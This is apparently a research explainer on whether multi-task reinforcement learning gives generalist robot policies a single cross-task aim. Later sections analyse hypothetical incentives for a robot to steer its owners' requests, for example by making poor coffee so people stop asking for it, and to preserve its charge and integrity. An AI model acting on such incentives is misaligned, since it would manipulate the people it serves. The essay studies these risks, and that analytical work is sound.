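# Does Reinforcement Learning Across Many Tasks Give a Generalist Robot Policy One Unified Objective?

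## What would it mean for a robot policy to have a unified objective?

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Such a network is a policy, meaning a rule that maps the robot's observations and instructions to actions. A generalist policy is one network that performs many tasks, with the task named in its input ("put the dishes in the sink", "fold the shirt"). Most VLAs first learn by copying human demonstrations. Increasingly, researchers then improve them with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the robot attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Multi-task RL does this for many tasks together, pooling the experience.

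Multi-task RL usually trains a policy to raise its average score over all the tasks. The result might be a single agent, with one measure of what is good and one aim that persists from task to task. It might instead be a collection of skills that share network weights but little else, each inactive until an instruction triggers it. A single agent could act on its own aim when an instruction is vague, missing, or in conflict with that aim, while a collection of skills would more likely just fail or do the wrong task.

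### From demonstrations to a base model

Several RL experiments start from π0.5 ("pi oh five"), a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, began with a vision-language model, a network that had already learned from web data to connect pictures with text, and trained it further on robot demonstrations. Each demonstration records what the cameras and joint sensors registered, which instruction was in force, and which movements the human operator commanded. Imitation learning adjusts the network's weights to maximise

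average over the demonstrations of log π(a | o, ℓ)

where o is the observation, ℓ the instruction, a a short run of movements (an "action chunk"), and π(a | o, ℓ) the probability that the network assigns to that chunk. In words: make the movements that the human made, in that situation and under that instruction, as probable as possible. Whether the dishes ended up in the sink appears nowhere in the formula. A little of it gets in by the back door, though. For the second stage of training Black and colleagues kept only robot episodes that succeeded and stayed under a length limit, so the network copied a selection of quick successes.

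About 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage came from other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks, captioned web images, and questions about pictures. The second stage concentrated on household work and added an "action expert", a smaller set of weights that generates smooth, continuous movements.

When the robot runs, π0.5 works in two steps. Given a broad instruction such as "put away the dishes", it first produces a short text naming the next subtask ("pick up the plate"), then produces movements based on the observation and that subtask. The second step doesn't receive the original instruction, so the overall task affects the movements only through the subtask text, which the network keeps rewriting as the scene changes. This way, the robot could clean a kitchen or bedroom in a home absent from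 its training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. So a robot can look as if it is pursuing a long-range goal after imitation alone, before any reinforcement learning, and coherent behaviour *within* a long task is weak evidence about aims that persist *between* tasks.

A policy at this stage is a base model, the starting point for further training. That training can cover many tasks jointly, or it can produce specialists, copies that each learn one task. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household manipulation for humanoid robots, produces specialists by fine-tuning the released π0.5 weights separately on each task, using 60 demonstrations per task.

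Much of the testing happens in simulation, most commonly on LIBERO. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023)、introduced 130 simulated robot-arm tasks in four suites, with written instructions and 50 human demonstrations for each task. In one suite, every task is to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the tasks differ in the location the instruction gives for the bowl. A second suite varies the object. A third varies only the goal, keeping the objects and their layout fixed. The fourth mixes all of these variations across 90 short tasks and 10 long ones. To check success, a program tests simple conditions, such as whether the bowl is on the plate or the drawer is open, and returns yes or no. The fixed-layout suite is particularly useful here because the policy can work out which task to do only from the instruction, not from the scene.

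### Reward, value and advantage at an espresso machine

A later Physical Intelligence model shows what RL adds. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA on jobs that included making a double espresso. The robot has 200 seconds to pick up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee), grind beans into it, tamp the grounds, lock it into the machine, fetch a cup, extract the shot and serve it, without any serious drops or spills.

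Reward is the score given at each time step during training. Here, every time step gives a reward of -1, success adds no further penalty, and failure adds a large one. The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. For a successful attempt, the return is minus the number of time steps taken, so making an espresso quickly earns a higher return than making one slowly.

The value function predicts the return from the current situation onward, given the instruction and how the policy usually behaves. In an invented example that counts seconds instead of control steps, the robot is holding a tamped portafilter in front of the machine, and attempts from this point usually need another 60 seconds, so the value is −60. If the portafilter slips out of the gripper, the value drops towards the failure penalty, well before anyone has marked the attempt as failed.

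Advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Amin and colleagues estimate it over a short stretch of N steps:

advantage = reward over the next N steps + value afterwards − value now

If the robot behaves as it usually does, the next ten seconds bring a reward of −10 and leave 50 seconds to go, so the advantage is −10 − 50 + 60 = 0. If it locks the portafilter in cleanly and only 40 seconds remain, the advantage is +10. If it fumbles and 70 remain, the advantage is −20. A single success label at the end of a 200-second attempt gives very little guidance about which of the thousands of movements helped, so the value function assigns credit by spreading that label back over the attempt.

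The critic is the network that learns the value function. Here it is separate from the policy and smaller, and it receives the instruction as an input, so the same critic can be used for tasks involving coffee, laundry and cardboard boxes. During training, it labels each recorded action's advantage as positive or negative relative to a threshold that differs by task. The policy then learns from all the data, good and bad, with the label added to its input as a few words of text. To get good behaviour, the engineers run the policy with the label set to "positive", which doesn't require the critic.

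### Agents and services

Before VLAs existed, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed the idea that a capable AI system might have no aim beyond the current request. Drexler disputed a common assumption in writing about advanced AI, that a very capable system would be one agent choosing its actions for their effect on the long-run future. Much of the concern about such agents arises because staying in operation and gathering resources are useful steps towards almost any goal. Drexler's alternative was a collection of AI services, each a task of bounded scope and duration that a system performs for a client. The standard example is translation, where the system receives text in one language and returns it in another. More knowledge of chemistry or history improves the translation but does not give the system a goal to pursue once the translation is finished.

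Drexler showed that asking whether a system maximises some quantity is too weak a test to tell agents from services. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern says that any chooser with suitably consistent preferences acts *as if* it maximised the expected value of some utility function. But a system that does nothing satisfies the conditions, and so does a system that acts only once, since neither can make inconsistent choices. An espresso robot and a translator also pass. It is more useful to call a system a unified agent if its behaviour across tasks is best explained by one set of goals of its own, and a bundle of services if its behaviour is best explained task by task, with each request supplying the goal.

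Generalist robot policies challenge this picture, because Drexler expected different services to come from substantially different systems. He found it implausible that the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving would be to train a single system on both by RL, and he pointed out how little learning carried over even between similar video games. π0.5 looks like a partial counterexample. One set of weights handles dishes, beds and laundry and answers questions about images, and when Black and colleagues left out the data from other robots, including laboratory tasks, performance on household chores fell markedly. But chores share arms, objects and physics in a way that driving and conversation do not, so the result counts against Drexler's forecast about architecture only for closely related tasks and leaves his wider forecast open.

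It also leaves the idea of a service standing. Drexler's own advice was to describe systems by what they do for a client and to set aside how engineers built them, and on that view one network can house a great many services. There is even some early evidence that an instruction can work as little more than a selector. Liu and colleagues found that their policies did no better with a language model's encoding of the full task description than with its encoding of a bare task number. (These were small networks learning a modest set of tasks, so the finding may well not carry over to a VLA.)

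Using a single network for many tasks removes the guarantee that what is learned for one task stays out of the others. If translation and route planning run on separate systems, the translator cannot plan a route, because it has no machinery for it. In a single network, the same weights are used for washing dishes and folding shirts, so a tendency learned in one task could in principle appear in the other. Finding out whether it does requires examining the trained network, not just its architecture.

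Early readers of Drexler's report raised a different objection, that a single system might outcompete a collection of services. Narrow services need interfaces, which add delay and lose information, while a system that keeps the whole situation in one place can respond faster and more coherently. Making each service more powerful reduces the number of interfaces, but each service then starts to resemble the agent it was supposed to replace.

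Drexler answers that people pay for the work AI systems do, such as driving or design, and that an open-ended will of the system's own adds nothing to that work. He argues that a comprehensive set of services would include one that coordinates the others behind a seamless interface, and that packing every ability into one agent hides the complexity of coordination without removing any of it. He concedes that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it.

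The second part of that answer is partly true by definition. If "services" covers anything an agent could do, then services can do it, though perhaps not as cheaply or as well. For robots, the objection has so far held up better than the answer on architecture, since one broad network is a strong competitor. But the pressure towards one network is pressure to carry out requests well, which does not obviously favour one *aim*. A kitchen robot that pursued some outcome of its own between requests would be a worse product. The first part of Drexler's answer therefore still holds up rather well for generalist policies.

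### Four claims that "unified objective" can mean

Someone who describes a generalist policy as having a unified objective may have any of these in mind:

1. Training maximises one formula that covers all the tasks.
2. One critic scores all the tasks.
3. The policy network itself holds a value signal, an estimate of how well things are going or how good an action is, and this signal guides its actions.
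4. The policy has a cross-task drive: a tendency to bring about some outcome whatever the instruction says, strong enough to shape actions.

Only the last item on the list would make the policy a unified agent. The others concern how the policy is trained or the mechanisms that produce its skills, and a system can satisfy any one of them without satisfying the next.

To check the claim about the training formula, it is enough to read the training code. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, state the formula in its standard form:

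J(π) = average over tasks c of V(s₀, c)

Here s₀ is the starting situation of a task and V(s₀, c) is the expected return from there on task c. The engineers set out to increase the average of V(s₀, c) over tasks, and they can pursue this without a critic, a network that predicts value. For example, filtered supervised fine-tuning, one of the methods that Korniak and colleagues test, runs the policy on all the training tasks, keeps the successful attempts, trains the policy to imitate them, and repeats.

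A shared critic is nearly as easy to establish in the weak sense that one set of critic weights learns from all the tasks. In a stronger sense, the critic must also have learned something common to the tasks. It would be evidence of this if the critic ranked actions correctly on a task absent from its training data, or if removing the data for one task made its scores on another less accurate.

Neither finding would put a value signal into the policy. Best-of-N sampling, another method in the same comparison, shows this most clearly. The policy proposes N candidate action chunks, the critic scores them for the current task, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. Behaviour improves even though the policy's weights don't change. The policy and critic together do use a value before each chunk, so someone who counts the pair as the robot's controller could say that the controller holds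 a value signal. The third claim is about the policy network alone because that is the part that remains when the critic is removed.

If the critic trains the policy instead of filtering its proposals, the policy shifts towards actions that score well, but it still need not store the scores. Doubling all the critic's values, or adding 10 to the value of every action available in a given situation, leaves the best action unchanged, so the best action does not determine the values. A network can therefore encode "turn the wrist now" without encoding how likely the coffee is to succeed. The espresso model's policy, however, learned to act both with and without the label "positive", so a researcher can compare the two probabilities for a given action and use Bayes' rule to recover a rough score for it. Some information about advantage is therefore implicit in the policy, but calling it a signal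 that guides the robot would be an overstatement, since the robot never makes this comparison in ordinary operation.

Evidence that a policy has a value signal has to come from inside the network. Researchers would need to estimate success from the policy's internal activity more accurately than they could from superficial cues such as elapsed time. They would then need to show that altering this activity changes the robot's actions to match. For example, they might lower the estimate during a good grasp and find that the robot lets go and tries again. Information that can be read from the network but has no effect on actions when altered would not be evidence of a value signal. Researchers would also need to run the same tests on the base model to see whether RL contributed to the signal, because human demonstrators also correct their mistakes, and imitating them could produce such a signal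 without RL.

Even a value signal that passed both tests could depend entirely on the instruction. With "make an espresso" in the input, a full portafilter is progress. With "fold the shirt", it is clutter. One can write the score that a policy in effect gives to an action as

q(o, a, ℓ) + λ · u(o, a)

where q depends on the instruction ℓ and u does not. A perfectly good value signal can consist of q alone. A cross-task drive requires some u that stays the same under every instruction, with a weight λ large enough to change which action comes out on top, for many different instructions. Nothing in the training formula supplies a u of this kind, and as Drexler noted, a trained system goes on exercising its skills without receiving any reward at all. (That does not show that u must be zero. Training can produce things that its formula never mentions.)

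The simplest behavioural tests for a drive give the policy a blank or irrelevant instruction and check whether it keeps bringing about the same outcome. A better test makes that outcome conflict with the instructed task. But a policy with only a habit can pass both tests. For example, an arm that always returns to the same resting position may do so only because the demonstrations ended there. A further test is to block the usual route to the outcome, since a policy with a drive would be more likely than one with only a habit to find another.

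Speed is a borderline case. The reward in the espresso work penalizes every time step on every task, so training pushes the policy to hurry whatever the instruction. Hurrying is better described as a manner of doing each job than as a common aim, because "finished quickly" has no meaning until an instruction defines what counts as finished. It would start to look like a drive if the robot ended episodes early without making the coffee, and did the same with the laundry.

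## Is maximising average reward over many tasks the same as having one goal?

Researchers who train one policy on many tasks usually describe the problem as a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, added a context, which stays fixed for a whole episode and settles which decision process the learner is facing. Their main example was a visitor to a website, whose age and device affect the response to every page. For a robot, the context is the task. Korniak and colleagues, who use this setting for their experiments on multi-task RL, take it to be a particular prompt in a particular scene. (The similar name "contextual decision process"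 belongs to a broader model. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), a context is whatever the learner observes at each step, so it changes all the time.)

An episode begins with an instruction c, drawn with probability p(c), and a starting state s₀. Taking action a in state s earns a reward R(s, a, c), and V(s₀, c) is the expected return as before, usually with later rewards discounted a little. The training objective from the previous section is then

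J(π) = E over c of V(s₀, c) = Σ p(c) · V(s₀, c)

with each instruction weighted by how often it comes up.

### One reward function, by bookkeeping

Adding the instruction c to the state s turns the many tasks into a single task. The new state is the pair (s, c), and the reward is R(s, a, c). The instruction stays fixed during an episode. This gives an ordinary decision process with one set of states and one reward function, and a policy that maximises its expected return also maximises J. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes this pair in its definition of the contextual problem.

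Training does maximise one formula covering all the tasks, but it would do so even if the tasks were making espresso, playing chess and translating Finnish, because the "one reward function" applies whichever scoring rule goes with the instruction. Hallak and colleagues disliked the construction for a related reason. The enlarged set of states falls into unconnected pieces, because no action leads from a state labelled "make an espresso" to a state labelled "fold the shirt". They thought it more compact to keep a separate model for each context.

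Maximising *some* reward function is an even weaker property than this suggests. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that you can construct one for any deterministic policy by giving zero reward for the action the policy takes in each state and a negative reward for every other action. Even a robot arm that only waves at a wall is optimal under such a reward function. Drexler's complaint that almost anything can be described as having a utility function applies here too.

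### Why the optimum splits

Suppose that three things hold. The policy observes the instruction, nothing the robot does affects which instruction comes up, and the network has enough capacity to behave in any way at all under each instruction. Write π_c for the policy's behaviour under instruction c. In an episode with instruction c, the robot never acts under any other instruction, so V(s₀, c) depends on π_c and on nothing else in the policy. The best total is then the total of the bests:

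max over π of Σ p(c) · V(s₀, c) = Σ p(c) · [max over π_c of V(s₀, c)]

One can therefore find the optimum by solving each task alone and putting the solutions side by side. The weights drop out. If 99 episodes in 100 ask for espresso and one asks for a folded shirt, the best way to fold the shirt is whatever it would have been with the proportions reversed, because folding it worse would not improve the coffee. (This is a fact about the optimum. On the way there, the weights can matter a great deal to how quickly each task improves, and some training methods rescale rewards task by task for that reason.)

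A single network trained on all the tasks can reach the maximum of J. So can a set of separately trained networks with a switch that reads the instruction and selects the right one. Hallak and colleagues remark that when the learner can observe which of K contexts it is in, it can learn K models. The second system is clearly a bundle of services, so even perfect maximisation of J does not establish whether a policy is a unified agent.

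Maximising J doesn't rule out an agent either. Where two courses of action earn the same return, J doesn't favour one over the other, and a policy could choose between them in the same way under every instruction. An instruction that never came up in training has p(c) = 0, so the robot's response to it doesn't affect J. This is often true of a blank instruction. The robot's behaviour under such instructions depends on how the network generalises, which can't be determined from the objective alone.

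### Sharing knowledge between goals

Training a thousand robot policies from scratch would be wasteful, because tasks have a lot in common and robot data is expensive. Two ideas that predate VLAs describe fairly precisely what tasks can share, and neither requires the tasks to have the same goal.

A universal value function approximator is a value function that takes a goal, g, as an extra input. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the usual V(s) with V(s, g). The values form a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. If the table has structure, a short list of numbers for each state and another for each goal can approximately reconstruct it. Each value is estimated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. In a small simulated maze of four rooms, three numbers for each state and three for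 each goal captured much of the pattern. One seemed to separate corners from interiors, and the other two appeared to encode the room.

The compressed table also fills in missing entries. Schaul and colleagues trained a network on goals in three of the rooms, and it produced values good enough to reach goals in the fourth. Its training had included states in the fourth room, but no goals there. Transfer of this kind would make a shared critic more than a store of separate value functions. But V(s, g) ranks states only once a goal g is given. It is a compact representation of many value functions, which can assign high values to completely different states.

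Successor features separate knowledge of what will happen from knowledge of what is wanted. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of features of that step:

r = φ · w

Here φ lists things that may happen, such as picking up an object or knocking into something, and w lists how much the current task rewards or penalises each. The successor features ψ of an action are the expected discounted totals of those events if the robot takes the action and then follows some policy. The value of the action is then

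Q = ψ · w

A hypothetical robot knows two ways to carry a cup of coffee. The features are "delivered" and "spilled". Carrying it carefully has ψ = (0.80, 0.05), and carrying it fast has ψ = (0.95, 0.40). If a spill subtracts as much reward as a delivery adds, w = (1, −1), and the careful way scores higher, 0.75 to 0.55. If spills don't matter, w = (1, 0), and the fast way scores higher, 0.95 to 0.80. The robot can switch methods without new experience because only w has changed.

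Barreto and colleagues added a way of combining stored policies. On a new task, the robot estimates the value of each available action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest estimate. They proved that the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy, apart from a penalty for errors in the estimated values. Borsa and colleagues then combined this method with the universal value function. Their network takes one input for the policy that the robot will follow and another for the task used to score that policy, so it can estimate how well the shirt-folding policy would do at clearing the table.

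Barreto and colleagues motivate the weights, w, with the example of an animal that values water more when thirsty and food more when hungry. Most people would call the animal one agent, even though its w keeps changing. The same mathematics describes a robot whose w changes with the instruction. But the animal's w changes with the state of its own body, in ways that keep it alive, while the robot's w is set by whoever gives the instruction.

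It also matters whether some entries of w are the same for every task. If every task deducts a point for a broken dish, the best policy under every instruction avoids breaking dishes, and an observer would see that preference in everything the robot does. Separate networks trained with the same deduction would each have the same preference. The solutions can therefore have something in common even though the splitting argument shows that they can be found separately.

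### Crowded networks and unclear requests

Each assumption behind the split can fail. If the network lacks the capacity to treat every instruction separately, improving one task can worsen another. Suppose a network can store only one grip force for both eggs and jars. The best force is 5 newtons for an egg and 15 for a jar, and the loss grows with the square of the error. With equal weights, the best shared setting is 10 newtons, which is too strong for eggs and too weak for jars. If eggs make up 80% of the episodes, the best setting is 7 newtons, so it now depends on the weights, which dropped out of the earlier calculation.

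A compromise like this links the tasks without giving the robot an aim, because a 7-newton grip isn't meant to achieve any outcome. It is also unclear how often large networks are this short of capacity. In Schaul and colleagues' mazes, behaviour stopped improving once each goal was represented by a short list of numbers, while longer lists kept making the predicted values more accurate. Related goals may need far less capacity than one would expect from how many there are, although a maze is much simpler than a kitchen.

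Ambiguous instructions cause a different sort of mixing. "Put the cup away" might mean the cupboard or the dishwasher. If 70% of such requests in training meant the cupboard, and the robot has no other evidence, J is higher if the robot chooses the cupboard. If only 40% had meant the cupboard, J would be higher for the dishwasher. In *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that when a context such as bad weather or a failing motor is hidden, the best action depends on the observed state and a belief, which is a probability for each possible context that the learner updates as it sees what happens. The same reasoning covers hidden intentions, provided that the scene or the user gives the robot some evidence about them. It may then be worth looking into the cup first to see whether it's dirty. Hallak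 and colleagues' algorithm for hidden contexts similarly explores first, then classifies the context, then acts on the classification.

This complicates the blank-instruction test for a cross-task drive. If making coffee was the most common task in training, a policy that always makes coffee when the instruction is blank may just be treating the blank as a very ambiguous request and defaulting to the most likely task. A clear instruction to do something else should override that default, but it should not remove a drive to make coffee.

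### When the next task counts too

In the standard setting, every episode starts from a fresh draw of the scene, so the state in which the robot leaves the kitchen affects nobody's score. A real kitchen carries over. Suppose that the robot can do its current task by method X or method Y, with these invented chances of success:

| Method | Current task | Next task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
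| Y | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Suppose policy X pushes the clutter to the back of the counter and policy Y puts it away. Each success earns one point. If the return stops when the current task ends, X is better, with an expected return of 0.95 to Y's 0.90. If the return also includes the next task, Y is better, with 1.80 to X's 1.45. Y gives up 0.05 on the current task to gain 0.40 on the next, so it is better whenever the next task has more than one-eighth of the weight of the current one.

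Robots do run into this problem. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on household skills in simulation, using demonstrations rather than RL. From clean starting positions, the robot picked up the right object in 28 of 29 attempts and placed an object on a surface in 6 of 6. When a supervising program chained the same skills into whole chores, the robot completed only 19.5% of the reference steps on average. It might stop with the target in view but out of reach, or open a door and lose sight of the next object.

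Compounding failures explain some of that drop. A chain of 13 steps that each succeed 90% of the time would get only about halfway, on average, before its first failure. But the supervising program allowed retries, which should have helped, and there is other evidence that inherited states lower success rates. *Long-VLA* (2025) reports that success on an individual task falls when the robot performs tasks one after another instead of starting each from a fresh scene. Rui and colleagues had small samples, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it seems fairly clear that the effect exists.

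*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021) trained a separate policy for each stage of assembling simulated furniture. Another network learned to recognise the states from which the next stage's policy could succeed, and each policy earned extra reward for finishing in a state that resembled them. The success rate was 56% on a chair and 87% on a table, compared with 0% and 59% for a method that only trained each policy to cope with whatever state the previous one left.

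What does a longer return do to the splitting argument? The return for the current task now has an extra term:

return = reward on this task + δ · F(state left behind)

where δ is the weight on the future and F(s) is the average, over whatever instruction might come next, of the value of starting from s. The best way to wash a cup now depends on how well the robot can do everything else, so nobody can solve the tasks one at a time. And if the next instruction is drawn independently of the current one, F is the same function under every instruction. It plays the part of u, the instruction-independent term in a policy's score for an action. A robot trained this way would have a reason to keep its workspace usable whatever it had been told to do.

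That is a meaningful common aim, though a mild one. Keeping the robot charged and undamaged would also raise F, so the aim might not stay mild in a more capable system. It still doesn't require a single network. Lee and colleagues used separate policies whose rewards accounted for what came next, although they knew which stage would follow and so could reward a specific handover instead of general tidiness.

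A longer return would also change how failures are attributed. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), an automated loop tried to repair robot skills by finding the step at which each attempt failed. If the robot misjudged an object's position, the subsequent reach, grasp and placement could all fail, and the loop targeted the wrong kind of skill for repair, sometimes for many rounds. Scoring each task alone risks the same error with X, because failures caused by the clutter it leaves behind are counted against something else.

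### Influence over the next instruction

The robot may also affect which task comes next. Suppose it succeeds at easy tasks with probability 0.9 and at hard ones with probability 0.5, and the next task is equally likely to be either. Its expected success on the next task is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If it can raise the chance of an easy task to 0.8, its expected success rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, without the robot getting better at either kind of task. If the return counts the next task's reward at full weight, the robot gains by giving up anything less than 0.12 of its success on the current task to make an easy task more likely. For example, it could leave the laundry basket in plain view so that people ask it to do the laundry, or make such poor coffee that they stop asking for it.

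*Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) sets out the mathematics for contexts that change in response to what the learner has done, using film recommendation as a test case. When the next context depends only on the present state, action and context, adding the context to the state again produces one ordinary decision process. This time, actions can lead from one task to another, such as from "make an espresso" to "fold the shirt", and a policy that maximises long-run reward will switch tasks this way if doing so increases that reward.

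One obvious safeguard is to stop counting reward at the end of each task. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners trained this way stay short-sighted. They define an incentive as present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given ample capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive through bad luck or lack of data.

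Krueger and colleagues' RL test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's reward by one point. Method X has the same structure. Constant cooperation averages 0 per round and constant defection averages −0.5. They set the learner to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect, and with a plain RL algorithm it nearly always did.

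The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards and the short-sighted learning rule stayed the same, but in large populations the learners often cooperated. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited later from their own earlier moves, so they scored better and were copied. Selection therefore favoured cooperation for its later benefits, which the learning rule ignored.

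Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, with no population to select from and no weight on future rewards. A learner that mostly repeats itself makes most of its cooperative moves just after other cooperative moves. Rewards are higher at those points because of the previous move, but the learner credits the current one. A robot's critic could conceivably make the same mistake in a home where scenes never reset. If a policy that tidies up usually starts its tasks in a tidy kitchen, tidying will look more useful for the current task than it is.

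Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the later benefits of one learner's actions go to the next learner in that copy. In the simple tests, it reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and very frequent selection. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing people a topic increased their interest in it. There, population-based training improved click predictions faster and also shifted users' interests further.

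All of these are toy systems. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma is a single number, and Krueger and colleagues built the opportunity for influence into each environment. The results show that a short-sighted reward does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, which is a much weaker claim than that deployed robots will manipulate their owners. The opportunity is absent from the experiments of Korniak and colleagues because each round of training collects a set number of episodes from every task on a fixed list. It would arise if robots learned from requests in people's homes. A company that kept whichever version had the highest success rate there would be running a slow, small form of population-based training.

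Much depends on how developers compare versions. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), which studies language models and their users as a system in which both adapt, notes that industry labs test candidate models by replaying recorded conversations. Because the users' questions are already fixed, replay can't reward a candidate for steering users towards easier ones, but it also can't reveal whether the candidate would do so. Robot developers can get similar protection by using a fixed list of instructions and resetting the scene, with the same limitation.

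## How is reinforcement learning applied to these models, and what does the critic share?

The formula J defines the goal as a high average return over tasks, but it doesn't identify which of a robot's movements deserve credit for a good return. Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter at a slightly wrong angle. The robot may have no trouble until it tries to lock the portafilter into the espresso machine, even though the mistake was in the grasp. Their method for tracing failures back to mistakes, released in November 2025, is RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). It relies on a critic that first learns from a large collection of tasks together, so the critic is one of the likelier places to find a shared measure of value.

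### The same reward for every task

RECAP scores every attempt at every task by the rule from the espresso example: −1 for each time step, nothing more for success, and a large penalty, C, for failure. The rule doesn't specify what counts as success, so people supply each task's goal by judging attempts against criteria for that task, such as the quality of a fold or the stability of a stack of boxes, and labeling each attempt a success or failure.

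The template does set one trade-off, between speed and reliability. If the failure penalty C equals 1,000 seconds of delay (an invented figure), a shortcut that saves 5 seconds is worth taking when it raises the chance of failure by less than about half a percentage point. But this trade-off applies only within a single attempt. The template has no term for giving up some success at one task to get more at another.

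### What the critic predicts

The critic has the same architecture as the policy, but its vision-language model has 670 million parameters instead of about 4 billion. Its output is a probability for each of 201 bins that together cover the range of possible returns. Amin and colleagues train it on what actually happened. For each moment in a recorded attempt, the correct answer is the bin containing the return from that moment to the end. Averaging over the bins gives a single value:

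V(o, ℓ) = Σ p(bin | o, ℓ) · (return for that bin)

If a robot facing a half-folded shirt has a 70% chance of finishing with a return of −0.2 and a 30% chance of failing with a return of −1, the value is 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.44. This predicts how the people and earlier policies in the data fare on average from such a position, which may be much worse than the best anyone could do. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate critic could be better in principle, but they found this one simple and very reliable.

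The returns in the example lie between −1 and 0 because RECAP rescales them for each task, using that task's maximum episode length. If the longest task took ten minutes, a ten-second task would fit into three or four of the 201 bins on a single scale in seconds, and the critic could barely distinguish a good start from a bad one. After rescaling, every task can use the full range.

A drawback of scaling values by each task's maximum length is that the same value represents different amounts of time on different tasks. If the maximum lengths match the time limits in the robot tests, a value of −0.25 means 50 seconds to go on an espresso (200-second limit) but 150 seconds to go on a cardboard box (600-second limit).

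### Turning values into labels

RECAP turns each recorded action's advantage into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". In the later rounds of training, it measures the advantage over 50 steps, which is one second at the robot's 50 commands per second.

Amin and colleagues set the threshold between the two labels separately for each task, so that a chosen share of the data counts as positive. During pre-training, that share is about 30% of a task's demonstration data. In later rounds, it is generally about 40% of the robot's own attempts. For T-shirts and shorts, they lowered it to about 10%, because the policy already folded those reliably but slowly, so they could be more selective. When an operator takes over to fix a mistake, the operator's actions bypass the critic and always count as positive.

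The policy then learns to imitate all the labelled data, though training omits the label 30% of the time. One reason for this indirect approach is that standard RL methods require the probability of a given action chunk under the policy. The policy generates smooth movements by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action chunk and doesn't readily provide that probability.

It may seem odd that imitation can produce a policy better than the one it imitates. Suppose that in the data the robot locks the portafilter in cleanly 20% of the time and fumbles 80% of the time, and that 90% of the clean attempts and 10% of the fumbles get a positive label. The positive examples then make up 18% + 8% = 26% of the data, and 18/26 of them, or 69%, are clean. A policy that has learned what positive examples look like, and always acts with the label set to "positive", will lock the portafilter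 in cleanly 69% of the time. The general formula is

improved policy ∝ π(a | o, ℓ) · [π(a | positive, o, ℓ) / π(a | o, ℓ)]^β

where β = 1 gives the 69% just calculated and β = 2 would give 95%. Higher isn't always better. Amin and colleagues found that large values of β can make the robot's motions too aggressive, so they mostly rely on the thresholds and keep β moderate.

The label's position in the input also matters. Like π0.5, the policy first produces the text of a subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then the movements. The label comes after the subtask text, so it directly affects only the likelihood of the movements. RECAP's reward signal therefore affects how the robot picks up the cup, and has much less effect on the decision to pick it up next. If the policy had long-range aims of its own, they would presumably show in its choice of subtask, which this signal affects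 least.

The critic's whole job is to score training data, since the robot runs without it. (*GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) extends RECAP by giving the policy a predicted value and a predicted future state as inputs.)

### One critic at first, then one per task

RECAP begins with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and many kinds of robot. Amin and colleagues train one critic on this mixture, and then one policy, with labels from that critic. From there each target task goes its own way:

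1. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task, with every action labelled positive.
2. Run it on the robot and record the attempts, with or without human corrections.
3. Fine-tune the critic on the data for this task, starting from the shared pre-trained critic.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the same data with the new labels, starting from the shared pre-trained policy.
5. Repeat from step 2 if necessary.

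Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the pre-trained weights, because Amin and colleagues found that this avoids drift. The result is a set of specialists, each with its own policy and critic. A "task" can be fairly broad. The café specialist makes lattes and iced Americanos as well as espresso, and wipes down the machine, while one of the laundry specialists handles 11 kinds of item. But the espresso data is never used to fine-tune the laundry specialists. The November 2025 version of the paper mentions a final generalist trained from scratch, but it reports RECAP results on the target tasks only for specialists.

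Those results are strong. The table compares the final specialists with the same models before they learned from their own attempts.

| Task | Data from the robot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
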